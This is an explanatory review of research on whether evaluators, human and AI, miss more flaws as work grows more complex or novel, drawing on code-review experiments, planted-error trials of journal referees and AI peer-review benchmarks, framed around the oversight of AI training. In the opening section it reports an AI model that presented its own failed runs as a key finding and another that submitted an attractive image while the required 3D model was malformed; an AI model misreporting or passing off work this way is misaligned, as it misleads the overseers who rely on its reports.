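# Does evaluator error grow with the novelty and complexity of what is evaluated?

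## Evaluator error, complexity and novelty

An evaluator is a person, panel or model that judges whether work is correct or good. Examples include code reviewers, journal referees, engineers who check a colleague's calculations and language models that grade exam answers. All of them sometimes pass flawed work and sometimes reject sound work. The evidence on whether they make these errors more often when the work is more complex or more novel is scattered across fields from hardware design to grant funding.

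The question matters for AI because developers train and release AI systems based on judgments of their outputs. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. Where no automatic test exists, the scores come from human raters or another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. Giving a flawed answer a high score does more harm here than in an ordinary inspection, because the model learns to produce more answers like it. Scoring errors also matter without training, when scores are used to choose among finished attempts. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and selecting the highest-rated of 4,096 attempts captured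 only about half the improvement that a perfect scorer would have.

Decisions about whole systems also depend on judgment. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents handle increasingly complex research tasks, while people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would require somebody to judge the documentation.

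AI work is also getting harder to check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that AI benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade. When they held models to the standard of their own staff at the research group Epoch AI, one model ran a pilot experiment with the output limit set so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A grader who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architectural job in which an AI model submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was malformed. Scoring such projects gets more expensive as models improve. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human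 Feedback*, said that developers can simply pay people to judge answers for now, but that this will eventually stop being true.

### Misses, false alarms, noise and bias

A miss is a flawed item, or a single flaw, that the evaluator lets through. A false alarm is a sound item that the evaluator rejects. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the evaluator rejects or flags, and the recognition rate is the share of sound items that it accepts. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these the true negative rate and the true positive rate, which are the standard statistical names. They call the maker of the work the "generator", whereas "producer" here covers people as well as models. They call a language model that grades work a "verifier", while other papers call it a language-model judge.

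Either rate alone is easy to game. An evaluator who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, gives that evaluator 50%, the same as a coin toss. But it gives 75% both to an evaluator with 95% detection and 55% recognition and to one with the numbers reversed, and the difference between them matters a great deal for a bridge or a grant proposal. Results also depend on whether a study counts items or flaws. A referee who rejects a paper for a bad reason, without noticing its real mistake, has detected a flawed item but missed a flaw.

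Errors also differ in whether adding evaluators reduces them. Noise is scatter in judgments that shrinks with averaging, so the average of four independent scores has half the noise of a single score. Averaging does not remove bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If all four evaluators score one point too high, the average is also one point too high.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used this distinction as a test in grant review. If knowing less about a proposal only adds random error to evaluators' judgments of its quality, their scores should vary more but have the same mean. A shift in the mean would indicate that something besides random error affects the scores.

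The same logic applies to pass-or-fail verdicts. If three evaluators vote independently on a flawed item and each has a 70% chance of catching the flaw, the majority catches it 78% of the time. If each evaluator's chance falls to 40%, the majority catches it only 35% of the time, which is worse than one evaluator alone. When work is so hard that the typical evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

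### What can make work hard to judge

Complexity is the number of interacting parts that someone must understand together to judge the work. Measures vary by field and include the size of a code change, the number of interdependent components, and the number of steps in an argument. Difficulty is how rarely competent solvers succeed. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models attempt each problem 64 times and took the average success rate, so a higher number means an easier problem. Complexity and difficulty often go together, but a payroll spreadsheet can be complex without being difficult, and a three-line puzzle can be difficult because it requires one unobvious idea.

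Novelty is a work's distance from the existing body of work in its field, while intellectual distance is the gap between the work and a particular evaluator's expertise. Boudreau and colleagues distinguish the two. A routine cardiology proposal, for example, is far from a neurologist's expertise but not novel, while a radical one may surprise even the people who know the subject best. Boudreau and colleagues varied intellectual distance by assigning evaluators to proposals at random. But no experimenter can make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it, so they could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

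All four of these describe the work or its relation to an evaluator. The producer's strength and the evaluator's ability are separate factors. A stronger producer makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder to see. An evaluator's ability might mean training, experience or, in Zhou and colleagues' study, how often the evaluating model can solve the same problems itself.

Outside the laboratory, hard tasks tend to go to strong producers, whose work tends to go to senior reviewers. Over the past few years, the tasks, the models that attempt them and the models that judge them have all changed at once, so we cannot identify the cause of a trend in evaluator error from the trend alone. Zhou and colleagues addressed this problem by having every model judge solutions from every model, so that each evaluator judged weak and strong producers' solutions to the same problems.

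### Where the true answer comes from

To count an evaluator's misses, researchers must know which items are flawed, and they can't learn this from the evaluator under study. Sometimes they have a reference answer, a known correct answer that an evaluator can compare with the work. Zhou and colleagues used reference answers to score their verifiers but hid them from the verifiers, because evaluators in practice seldom have one. When no trustworthy answer is available, researchers plant errors, wait for later outcomes, commission a deeper re-audit or use machine-checked proof.

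When researchers plant flaws in work that seems sound, they know exactly what there is to find, but these flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code that describes digital circuits. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which another model had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. An artificial bug such as a swapped operator changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug is part of code that the model wrote to look right.

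The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries. Checks that relied on a language-model judge held back 70–90% of planted errors, while the full scoring system held back 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself had produced. The 70–90% figure overstates how well the checks caught planted errors, because the system already held back a third or more of the untouched answers.

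Detection rates also depend on which errors are planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system detected blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so an experimenter can raise or lower the detection rate by choosing the severity. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) cautions that its benchmark has equal numbers of errors from each category, while the categories that AI reviewers handle badly could be the common or important ones in real papers. Counting the planted errors an evaluator finds also doesn't measure its false alarms, unless someone checks its other complaints.

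Checking evaluators against later outcomes, such as whether software crashes or a funded project delivers, avoids the need for artificial flaws. But outcomes are available mainly for work that somebody accepted. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, so no one learns whether those rejections were false alarms. Outcomes also undercount misses, because an undersized beam causes no trouble until it has to carry a heavy enough load. Even when a research project is finished, its outcome is weak evidence of the proposal's quality. Boudreau and colleagues describe true quality as hard to infer at that point, and they designed their study so as not to need it.

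A deeper re-audit, in which more careful evaluators spend more time on the same work, can change the results a great deal. Before *RTLReviewBench* audited its answer key, most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source, which looked like a blind spot. All the apparent misses came from three faulty test items, and nine of the twelve models missed nothing on the rest. But auditors may share the blind spots of the people they check, and if they re-examine only the items that already look suspicious, they will not find the misses in other items. For some questions, a more careful expert is no more authoritative than the first one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (hiding aims that its developers would not accept). Human experts can disagree about such a question even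 after it has been separated from a larger one.

Machine-checked proof comes closest to certainty. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (on the number line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. That is, there is some point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. Reversing the order of the two clauses gives the statement that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader would think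 the original theorem had been proved. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a translator that changes "odd" to "prime": the software accepts the altered sentence if it is also valid Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria, which *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises, therefore begin by requiring that the formal statement match a trusted version. The files must also compile cleanly, the theorem proved must be exactly the target, and an independent kernel must confirm it. Even then, the check settles only whether the result is correct, and the value of novel work is often harder to judge than its correctness. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) contains a theorem to the effect that a perfect proof checker does not help in covering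 the full range of valuable results, as opposed to merely valid ones.

### Why better output does not imply better evaluators

People who rely on checked work usually see only what the evaluator accepted. The share of flaws in that pile depends on the evaluator's two rates and on how much flawed work came in. Write *f* for the share of incoming items that are flawed, *D* for the detection rate and *R* for the recognition rate. The flawed share of accepted work is then

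*f*(1 − *D*) / [*f*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *f*)*R*].

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of sound items and catches 70% of flawed ones. If half of 1,000 items are flawed, the evaluator accepts 450 sound items and 150 flawed ones, so 25% of the accepted work is flawed. If the work becomes harder to judge and the evaluator catches only 40% of flawed items, it accepts 300 of them alongside the same 450 sound ones, and the flawed share of accepted work rises to 40%. If the producer then improves until only 100 of the 1,000 items are flawed, the same weakened evaluator accepts 810 sound items and 60 flawed ones, and the flawed share drops to about 7%.

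| | Original case | Detection falls | Detection falls, producer improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming items that are flawed | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Recognition rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Accepted items that are flawed | 25% | 40% | 7% |
| Rejected items that are sound | 12.5% | 20% | 69% |

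Accepted work can thus be much better even when the evaluator is worse. The share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to 85%, because most items are now sound and the evaluator is good at accepting sound items. The evaluator's decline shows only in its detection rate and balanced accuracy. More than two-thirds of the rejected work is now good. The 7% figure is low only because the producer now makes few flawed items. If half the incoming work were flawed again, the flawed share of accepted work would return to 40%.

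### Two expectations

People often expect checking to be easier than making, which would let evaluators keep up with producers more skilled than themselves. Leike, then at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The same seems true in everyday life, where comparing two smartphones is far easier than building one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that making something requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging a finished candidate does not.

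The opposing expectation is that checking intricate or unfamiliar work takes nearly the same understanding as making it, because a flaw can be anywhere and the evaluator has to rebuild the reasoning to find it. Leike acknowledged that rewriting a piece of code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which language models seem to be better at generating than at verifying.

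If checking still takes little effort as work grows more complex, evaluators should detect flaws about as well as before, at least where a flaw is plain once someone looks at the right spot. But if checking requires the understanding needed to do the work, detection should fall at about the point where the evaluator could no longer have done it.

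## Code review as changes grow larger

In code review, a developer other than the author reads new code before it becomes part of the product. Reviewers usually read only the change, also called a patch or pull request, which is the set of lines the author wants to add, remove or alter. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author fixes the code or defends it until the reviewer approves it. Changes range from a single line to many thousands, so code review is a good place to study whether the size of the work affects how many flaws evaluators miss.

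In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli studied teams at Microsoft and found that catching defects was the main motive for review, but that reviews were less about defects than people expected. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that about 15% of review comments at the company pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Many comments on a change are therefore weak evidence that the reviewer caught its bugs.

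### Bugs that span several parts of a change

A reviewer can find some bugs only by comparing two pieces of code. In an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reported in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, one code change lets users reorder columns in a text editor's file browser by dragging them. A method in one file takes a column's old position and then its new one, but a line in another file calls that method with the new position first. To catch the bug, a reviewer has to remember the order the method expects while reading the call, or become suspicious and go back to check.

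Baum and colleagues call this a delocalized defect. The change also has two local bugs, where the code checks column positions against the wrong limits. A reviewer can spot those without looking anywhere else.

Delocalized bugs should get harder to find as changes grow, because more pairs of parts could conflict. A change with 3 parts has 3 pairs, and one with 21 parts has 210. In most pairs, the two parts are unrelated, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter.

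Code review uses working memory, the short-term store that people rely on while processing information. It holds only a few items at once, but an experienced programmer can treat a familiar pattern of several lines as one item. If working memory limits code review, people with more of it should find more delocalized bugs, which can only be found by relating separate parts of the code, but have no particular advantage with local ones.

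### An experiment on size and working memory

Baum and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, who spent a median of 84 minutes on the experiment. Each participant reviewed one small change and two large ones in a web browser. All three changes came from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the participants had contributed to. The large changes already contained three bugs, and the researchers planted more, ranging from misspelled messages to a possible stall in code that runs several tasks at once. They asked participants to look only for bugs, to report anything suspicious even when unsure, and to take as long as they needed.

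| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (a count of paths through the code) | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Bugs present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share of bugs found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of delocalized bugs found | 76% | 35% | 21% |
| Share of local bugs found | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Average review time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

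Reviewers found 59% of the bugs in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Because the choice of planted bugs could distort that comparison, Baum and colleagues also compared detection of a single bug type, swapped arguments, as in the column example. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) caught the swap. Change A contained two such swaps, and reviewers caught them only 32–40% of the time. Among the 25 people who reviewed change A before change B, ten caught the swap in the small change but missed the first one in change A, and nobody did the reverse. All four planned comparisons were statistically significant, with large effects.

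Detection of local bugs fell less, from 50% in the small change to 35% and 41% in the large ones. This fits the idea that size hurts review most when the reviewer must relate distant parts of the work. But the small change had only two local bugs, and the researchers did not match them in type to those in the large changes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Forty-five of the participants took a working memory test in which they memorised sequences of letters while solving arithmetic problems. Their scores had a modest rank correlation with the number of delocalized bugs they found (0.24) and essentially none with the number of local bugs (−0.01). A high score seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalized bugs but didn't guarantee it. Review time correlated more strongly with finding delocalized bugs (0.44), and regular practice at reviewing also helped.

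This is evidence that working memory helps reviewers find delocalized bugs, but it doesn't establish that overloaded memory caused the drop in performance on the large changes. If it had, reviewers with low working memory scores should have declined the most between the small change and the large ones. Baum and colleagues tested for that difference and found nothing close to statistical significance. They concluded that reviewers might have been overloaded despite trying hard, or might have put in less effort than the large changes needed. The second explanation is consistent with the time reviewers spent, which fell from 16 seconds per line on the small change to between 3 and 7 on the large ones.

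The design has other weaknesses. The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the drop, though probably not much, because reviewers caught the swaps in change A about as often when they reviewed it last as when they reviewed it second. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 42 did not finish the experiment or had to be excluded, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small change. The remaining group was probably better and more motivated than developers in general, and Baum and colleagues expect stronger effects in a more typical sample. None of the participants knew the code base, and the code had far more bugs than reviewers normally see.

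The researchers also tested whether a better reading order would help. Their theory was that reviewers have less to remember when related parts appear next to each other. Each participant reviewed two large changes, one in a better order and one in a worse order. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 bugs per hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but the results varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The most promising comparison kept each file's parts together and varied only the order around them. The medians there were 8.7 and 5.5, but with 18 participants the difference was still not statistically significant. Half of all participants (26) thought the change in the worse order was more complicated, while 13 thought the opposite.

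### Splitting a change in two

Reviewers often complain about tangled changes, which mix unrelated pieces of work. Di Biase and colleagues, in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), tested whether separating the pieces helps. Their 28 participants, who were professional developers and graduate students, practised on a small Java version of an arcade game. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines across seven files. The changes added a new behaviour for one of the game's enemies and reorganised code that all the enemies share. Half the participants received everything as one pull request, and half received two, one for each purpose. The code contained three planted bugs.

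Splitting the change did not improve detection. The 14 people with the tangled version found 20 bugs between them out of a possible 42 (48%), and the 14 with the split version found 17 (40%). The difference is well within chance (p = 0.6), but with groups this small, the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Review times were similar.

The groups did differ in false alarms. Reviewers of the tangled version raised six complaints about correct code, and reviewers of the split version raised one (p = 0.03). In one of the six, a reviewer objected that a loop never used a variable, when that variable determined how many times the loop ran. Another reviewer wanted to move a method in the belief that only one class used it, but other classes used it too. That reviewer had missed a connection to code elsewhere, which is also how reviewers miss delocalized bugs. The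 finding needs replication because it rests on seven comments and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes.

The result does not conflict with Baum and colleagues' finding. They compared a small amount of code with a large amount, while di Biase and colleagues gave every reviewer the same code and varied only how it was divided, so the amount each reviewer had to understand stayed the same.

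### Bugs found per thousand lines

Much of the common advice to keep reviews short comes from a ten-month study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. In the study, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the number of bugs found per thousand lines fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the maximum. The company that made Cisco's review software also did the analysis, and the statistical details are in a book, not the article.

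The article treats bugs found per thousand lines as a measure of how effective the reviewers were. But that number is the product of two others:

bugs found per thousand lines = bugs present per thousand lines × detection rate.

The number of bugs reviewers find per line can fall as changes grow larger, either because reviewers catch a smaller share of the bugs or because larger changes have fewer bugs per line. Large changes often include code that the author only moved or renamed, which might well contain fewer mistakes than the same amount of new code.

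Baum and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading the number of bugs found per thousand lines can be, because the researchers knew how many bugs were present. Reviewers found 57 bugs per thousand lines in the small change and 6 in change A, a drop of almost 90%. The share of bugs they caught fell much less, from 59% to 35%. The rest of the drop occurred because the code in change A had fewer bugs, 18 per thousand lines compared with 97 in the small change. Reviewers also found more than twice as many bugs per thousand lines in change B as in change A, although they caught 35% of the bugs in each.

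The same ambiguity arose in the Cisco study over a different question. In about 15% of reviews, authors had annotated their code for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found barely any bugs in this code. The authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The analysts read a random sample of 300 such reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers argued with the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the code. The article doesn't describe a similar check for large reviews.

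Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, faced the problem directly when they studied 88 inspections of a compiler that Lucent Technologies was building for its telephone-switch programmers. (An inspection is a more formal review, in which reviewers read the code separately and then meet.) They could not calculate a detection rate, because nobody knew how many bugs the code contained. They considered three substitutes:

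- Bugs found per thousand lines, which were available immediately but inaccurate, since using them meant assuming that all the code was equally buggy.
- An estimate from the overlap between reviewers. If two people independently find 10 bugs each and 5 are the same, there are probably about 20 in total. But the Lucent reviewers often found completely different bugs, and the method broke down.
- A count of the bugs that surfaced later in testing and use. This is the most accurate substitute, but it takes years and still leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered.

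Later in the project, the number of real bugs found per inspection fell, while the number of issues that reviewers raised did not. Porter, Siy and colleagues offered two explanations in a follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997). Reviewers might have been getting worse at finding bugs, or programmers might have been making fewer of them, and the counts were not enough to determine which.

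The Cisco analysts also found fewer bugs per thousand lines when reviewers read faster, and they advised a limit of 400–500 lines an hour. A reviewer who sets aside an hour will read 200 lines slowly or 2,000 lines quickly. If the reviewer catches a smaller share of the bugs in the larger change, the cause may be haste rather than the difficulty of reviewing more code. Allowing more time can fix haste, but it may not help a reviewer who cannot keep track of how the parts fit together.

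Reading speed alone doesn't determine how many bugs reviewers find either. The Cisco article suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Baum and colleagues' participants read change A at about 1,200 lines an hour and still found a third of its bugs, perhaps because much of the change was moved code. Finding bugs also makes a review longer, since writing them up takes time. Porter and colleagues left review time out of their statistical model for that reason, and the same caution applies to the link between review time and detection in Baum and colleagues' experiment.

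### Bugs that reviewers let through

Another approach is to look for bugs that surfaced after approval. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues did this for 28,127 reviews of code that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, added to its product in 2013. They traced the lines each bug fix removed back to the change that had last touched them. If that change was older than the bug report, they counted its review as having missed a bug.

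By this measure, 54% of the reviews missed at least one bug. Reviews missed bugs more often when the change was larger or spread over more files, even though the researchers had excluded the largest 5% of changes. The method probably overcounts missed bugs, because Mozilla's records don't separate bug reports from feature requests. If a developer replaced an old line to add a feature, the method could count the old line as a bug. It also undercounts them by leaving out bugs that nobody had fixed by the time the study ended.

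The link with size has the same weakness as the Cisco figures, though in the opposite direction. A larger change gives its author more chances to make a mistake, so it is more likely to contain a missed bug even if reviewers are just as good at finding each one. Suppose authors make 10 bugs per thousand lines and reviewers always catch 60% of them. A change of 34 lines, the median at Mozilla, then has a 13% chance of getting through with at least one bug, while a change of 340 lines has a 74% chance. Someone deciding whether to trust an approved change may care most about that chance, but it doesn't show whether reviewers got worse at finding bugs.

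Baum and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence than either field study that the detection rate falls as changes grow, even though it had only 50 participants and three code changes. The field studies are consistent with a falling detection rate, but also with a constant one.

### Familiarity with the code

How well reviewers do also depends on who they are. At Lucent, Porter and colleagues randomly varied the number of reviewers on a team, the number of teams, and whether the author fixed the first team's bugs before the second team looked. Two reviewers did better than one, but four did no better than two, and the other two factors made no significant difference. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta reported that the size of the code, its function and the particular reviewers explained 50% of the variation in the results, while the structure of the process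 explained 3%.

Part of that 50% has nothing to do with reviewers' ability, because the model predicted how many bugs reviewers found, and some pieces of code had more bugs to find. Reviewers found more bugs in larger pieces, with a correlation of 0.40. The differences between reviewers are more informative, because the researchers assigned people to inspections at random. Having either of two particular people from the regular pool of eleven on an inspection made a marked difference to the number of bugs found. Porter and colleagues had no readily available measure of code complexity or reviewers' experience, so they couldn't use the model to explain why those two stood out.

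Czerwonka and colleagues' data from Microsoft suggest that the usefulness of review comments depends partly on how well the reviewer knows the code. When reviewers were new to a part of the code base, the developers who wrote the changes judged 33% of their comments useful. This rose to about 67% by the third time a reviewer worked on the same part, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. Each review covered a different change, so the improvement didn't come from rereading the same one. In the terms used earlier, the intellectual distance between the reviewer and the work had shrunk.

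The share of useful comments is a better measure of wasted effort than of missed bugs, since most comments at Microsoft were not about bugs and the share doesn't count what reviewers overlooked. A newcomer who doesn't know why the code is built a certain way is likely to question things that are fine. The people who reviewed the same code three times may also have differed from those who reviewed it once, for example by belonging to the team that owned it. The share of useful comments also fell as the number of files grew, noticeably from about 20 files.

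The Mozilla results on experience are mixed. Reviewers who had completed more reviews overall missed fewer bugs, and those with long review queues missed more. The final model included experience with the particular module for only one of the four datasets, Firefox for Android, where reviewers with more of this experience missed slightly more bugs. One possible reason is that the people who know a module best get its hardest changes, which would make them look worse than they are.

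### People reviewing AI-written code

Since these studies, AI has greatly increased the amount of code that people have to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks reviews in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, from early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% over that period. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share may be higher because AI use doesn't always leave a trace.

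As the volume of code grew, people other than the author formally reviewed a smaller share of pull requests and wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines in those they did review. If the volume of code nearly triples and reviewers have the same number of hours, they have about a third as much time for each line. Review also declined for pull requests without traces of AI use. Those with traces got less review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who submitted the code more than how they wrote it.

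This resembles the older pattern in that people gave each line less attention as the amount of code grew. But more code per contributor doesn't necessarily mean larger changes, and fewer comments per thousand lines could mean either less careful reviewers or cleaner code. The audit uses comments as a rough measure of attention and doesn't count the bugs reviewers missed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also studies review activity, comparing how people respond to AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Review activity alone can't show whether reviewers have become worse at detecting bugs.

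AI-written code may be harder to review than human code of the same size. The language models in *RTLReviewBench* missed more of the bugs a model had made than of the artificial ones, and people may have the same trouble. A human author can also usually explain why a line is there, which may be harder for someone who submits code that a model wrote. But a model might make fewer of the careless slips that reviewers now spend time on. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among people who review AI-written changes.

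Using an AI reviewer does not remove the problem of size. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cites research in which automated reviewers did better on simple modifications than on changes that required a broad understanding of the code base. If the reviewer is related to the model that wrote the code, the two may also share blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not measure this in a large collection of real reviews, because nobody knew which bugs the code contained. It proposes planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and, separately, comparing human and AI-written changes of the same size, language and type of task. An experiment that combined the two and used human reviewers could show whether people miss more bugs in AI-written code, and whether the gap widens as changes get larger.

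## Errors planted in scientific papers

Most field studies of code review could not measure detection rates because nobody knew how many bugs the code contained. Medical editors had the same problem with referees, the outside experts who advise journals on whether to publish a paper. In the 1990s, some editors began planting errors in manuscripts. The experimenter takes a real paper or writes a fictitious one, inserts a known number of flaws, sends it to referees and counts how many the referees report.

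### Human referees

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who returned a review missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

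The same year, Godlee and two colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. Of the 420 reviewers who received it, 221 replied, and they commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are or when they have to sign their reports, but neither condition affected the number of weaknesses they noticed.

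*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported a larger trial with about 600 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three published papers, with nine major and five minor errors added to each. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a self-taught package and a third received no training. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

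Training helped a little. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who attended the workshop and 3.14 for those who used the self-taught package. By the third paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' starting scores. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from the studies available by 2022 that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

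Reviewers did much better if we count the flawed papers they rejected instead of the errors they found. The untrained group found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of the group recommended rejecting it. Some may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, who reviewed a manuscript for one such study, did that. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she wrote that many reviewers would have sent a quick paragraph to "hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to their day jobs.

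This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in the procedure for assigning patients to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The 76% rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because no reviewers received the original papers for comparison, so the trial doesn't show how many would have rejected those too.

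Complexity probably doesn't explain most of these misses. Schroter and colleagues describe the three papers as straightforward accounts of randomised trials, and they chose topics that apply to all areas of health care so that few reviewers would lack the relevant knowledge. Reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because judging context takes knowledge from outside the paper.

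Reviewers also differ widely in how many flaws they find. Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly. The rate at which reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of how many flaws they could find.

The rate at which referees miss natural errors is harder to estimate. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study of the reviews that retracted papers had received before publication. In 73.8% of those reviews, the referee missed the problem that later led to the retraction. That is close to the miss rate for planted errors, but the study probably overstates how often referees miss serious problems, because its sample excludes papers that journals rejected after referees caught such a problem.

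### AI referees

Researchers now run the same kind of trial on language models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the experimenter planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models found the first set too easily, so he replaced it with a harder one. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. The paper cites a similar study across eight subject areas, and the best configuration in that study found 71.6% of the errors.

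*Auditing AI peer reviewers* covers 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each altered copy contained one false statement about a cited work, one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error, such as a method that doesn't match the results. The table shows the share of errors that three of the strongest systems caught. GPT-5.5 had long instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had similar instructions and could run programs. Skepthical, which the benchmark's creators built, combines models from three companies and always downloads and reads cited papers.

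| System and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Code, machine learning | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
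| Skepthical, machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |

Weaker evaluators did far worse on the same papers. When the only instruction was to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two small models that other developers had built specifically to review papers caught less than 3%.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the lowest detection rates for general-purpose models. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference, and the two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12% of them. Both models are much weaker than the best systems in the other trials. Human reviewers had given the clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear accepts 6.8, while the models' average scores for every group of papers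 were between 7.0 and 8.1. When Alharbi supplied the papers' figures along with the text, the models gave higher scores and caught fewer errors.

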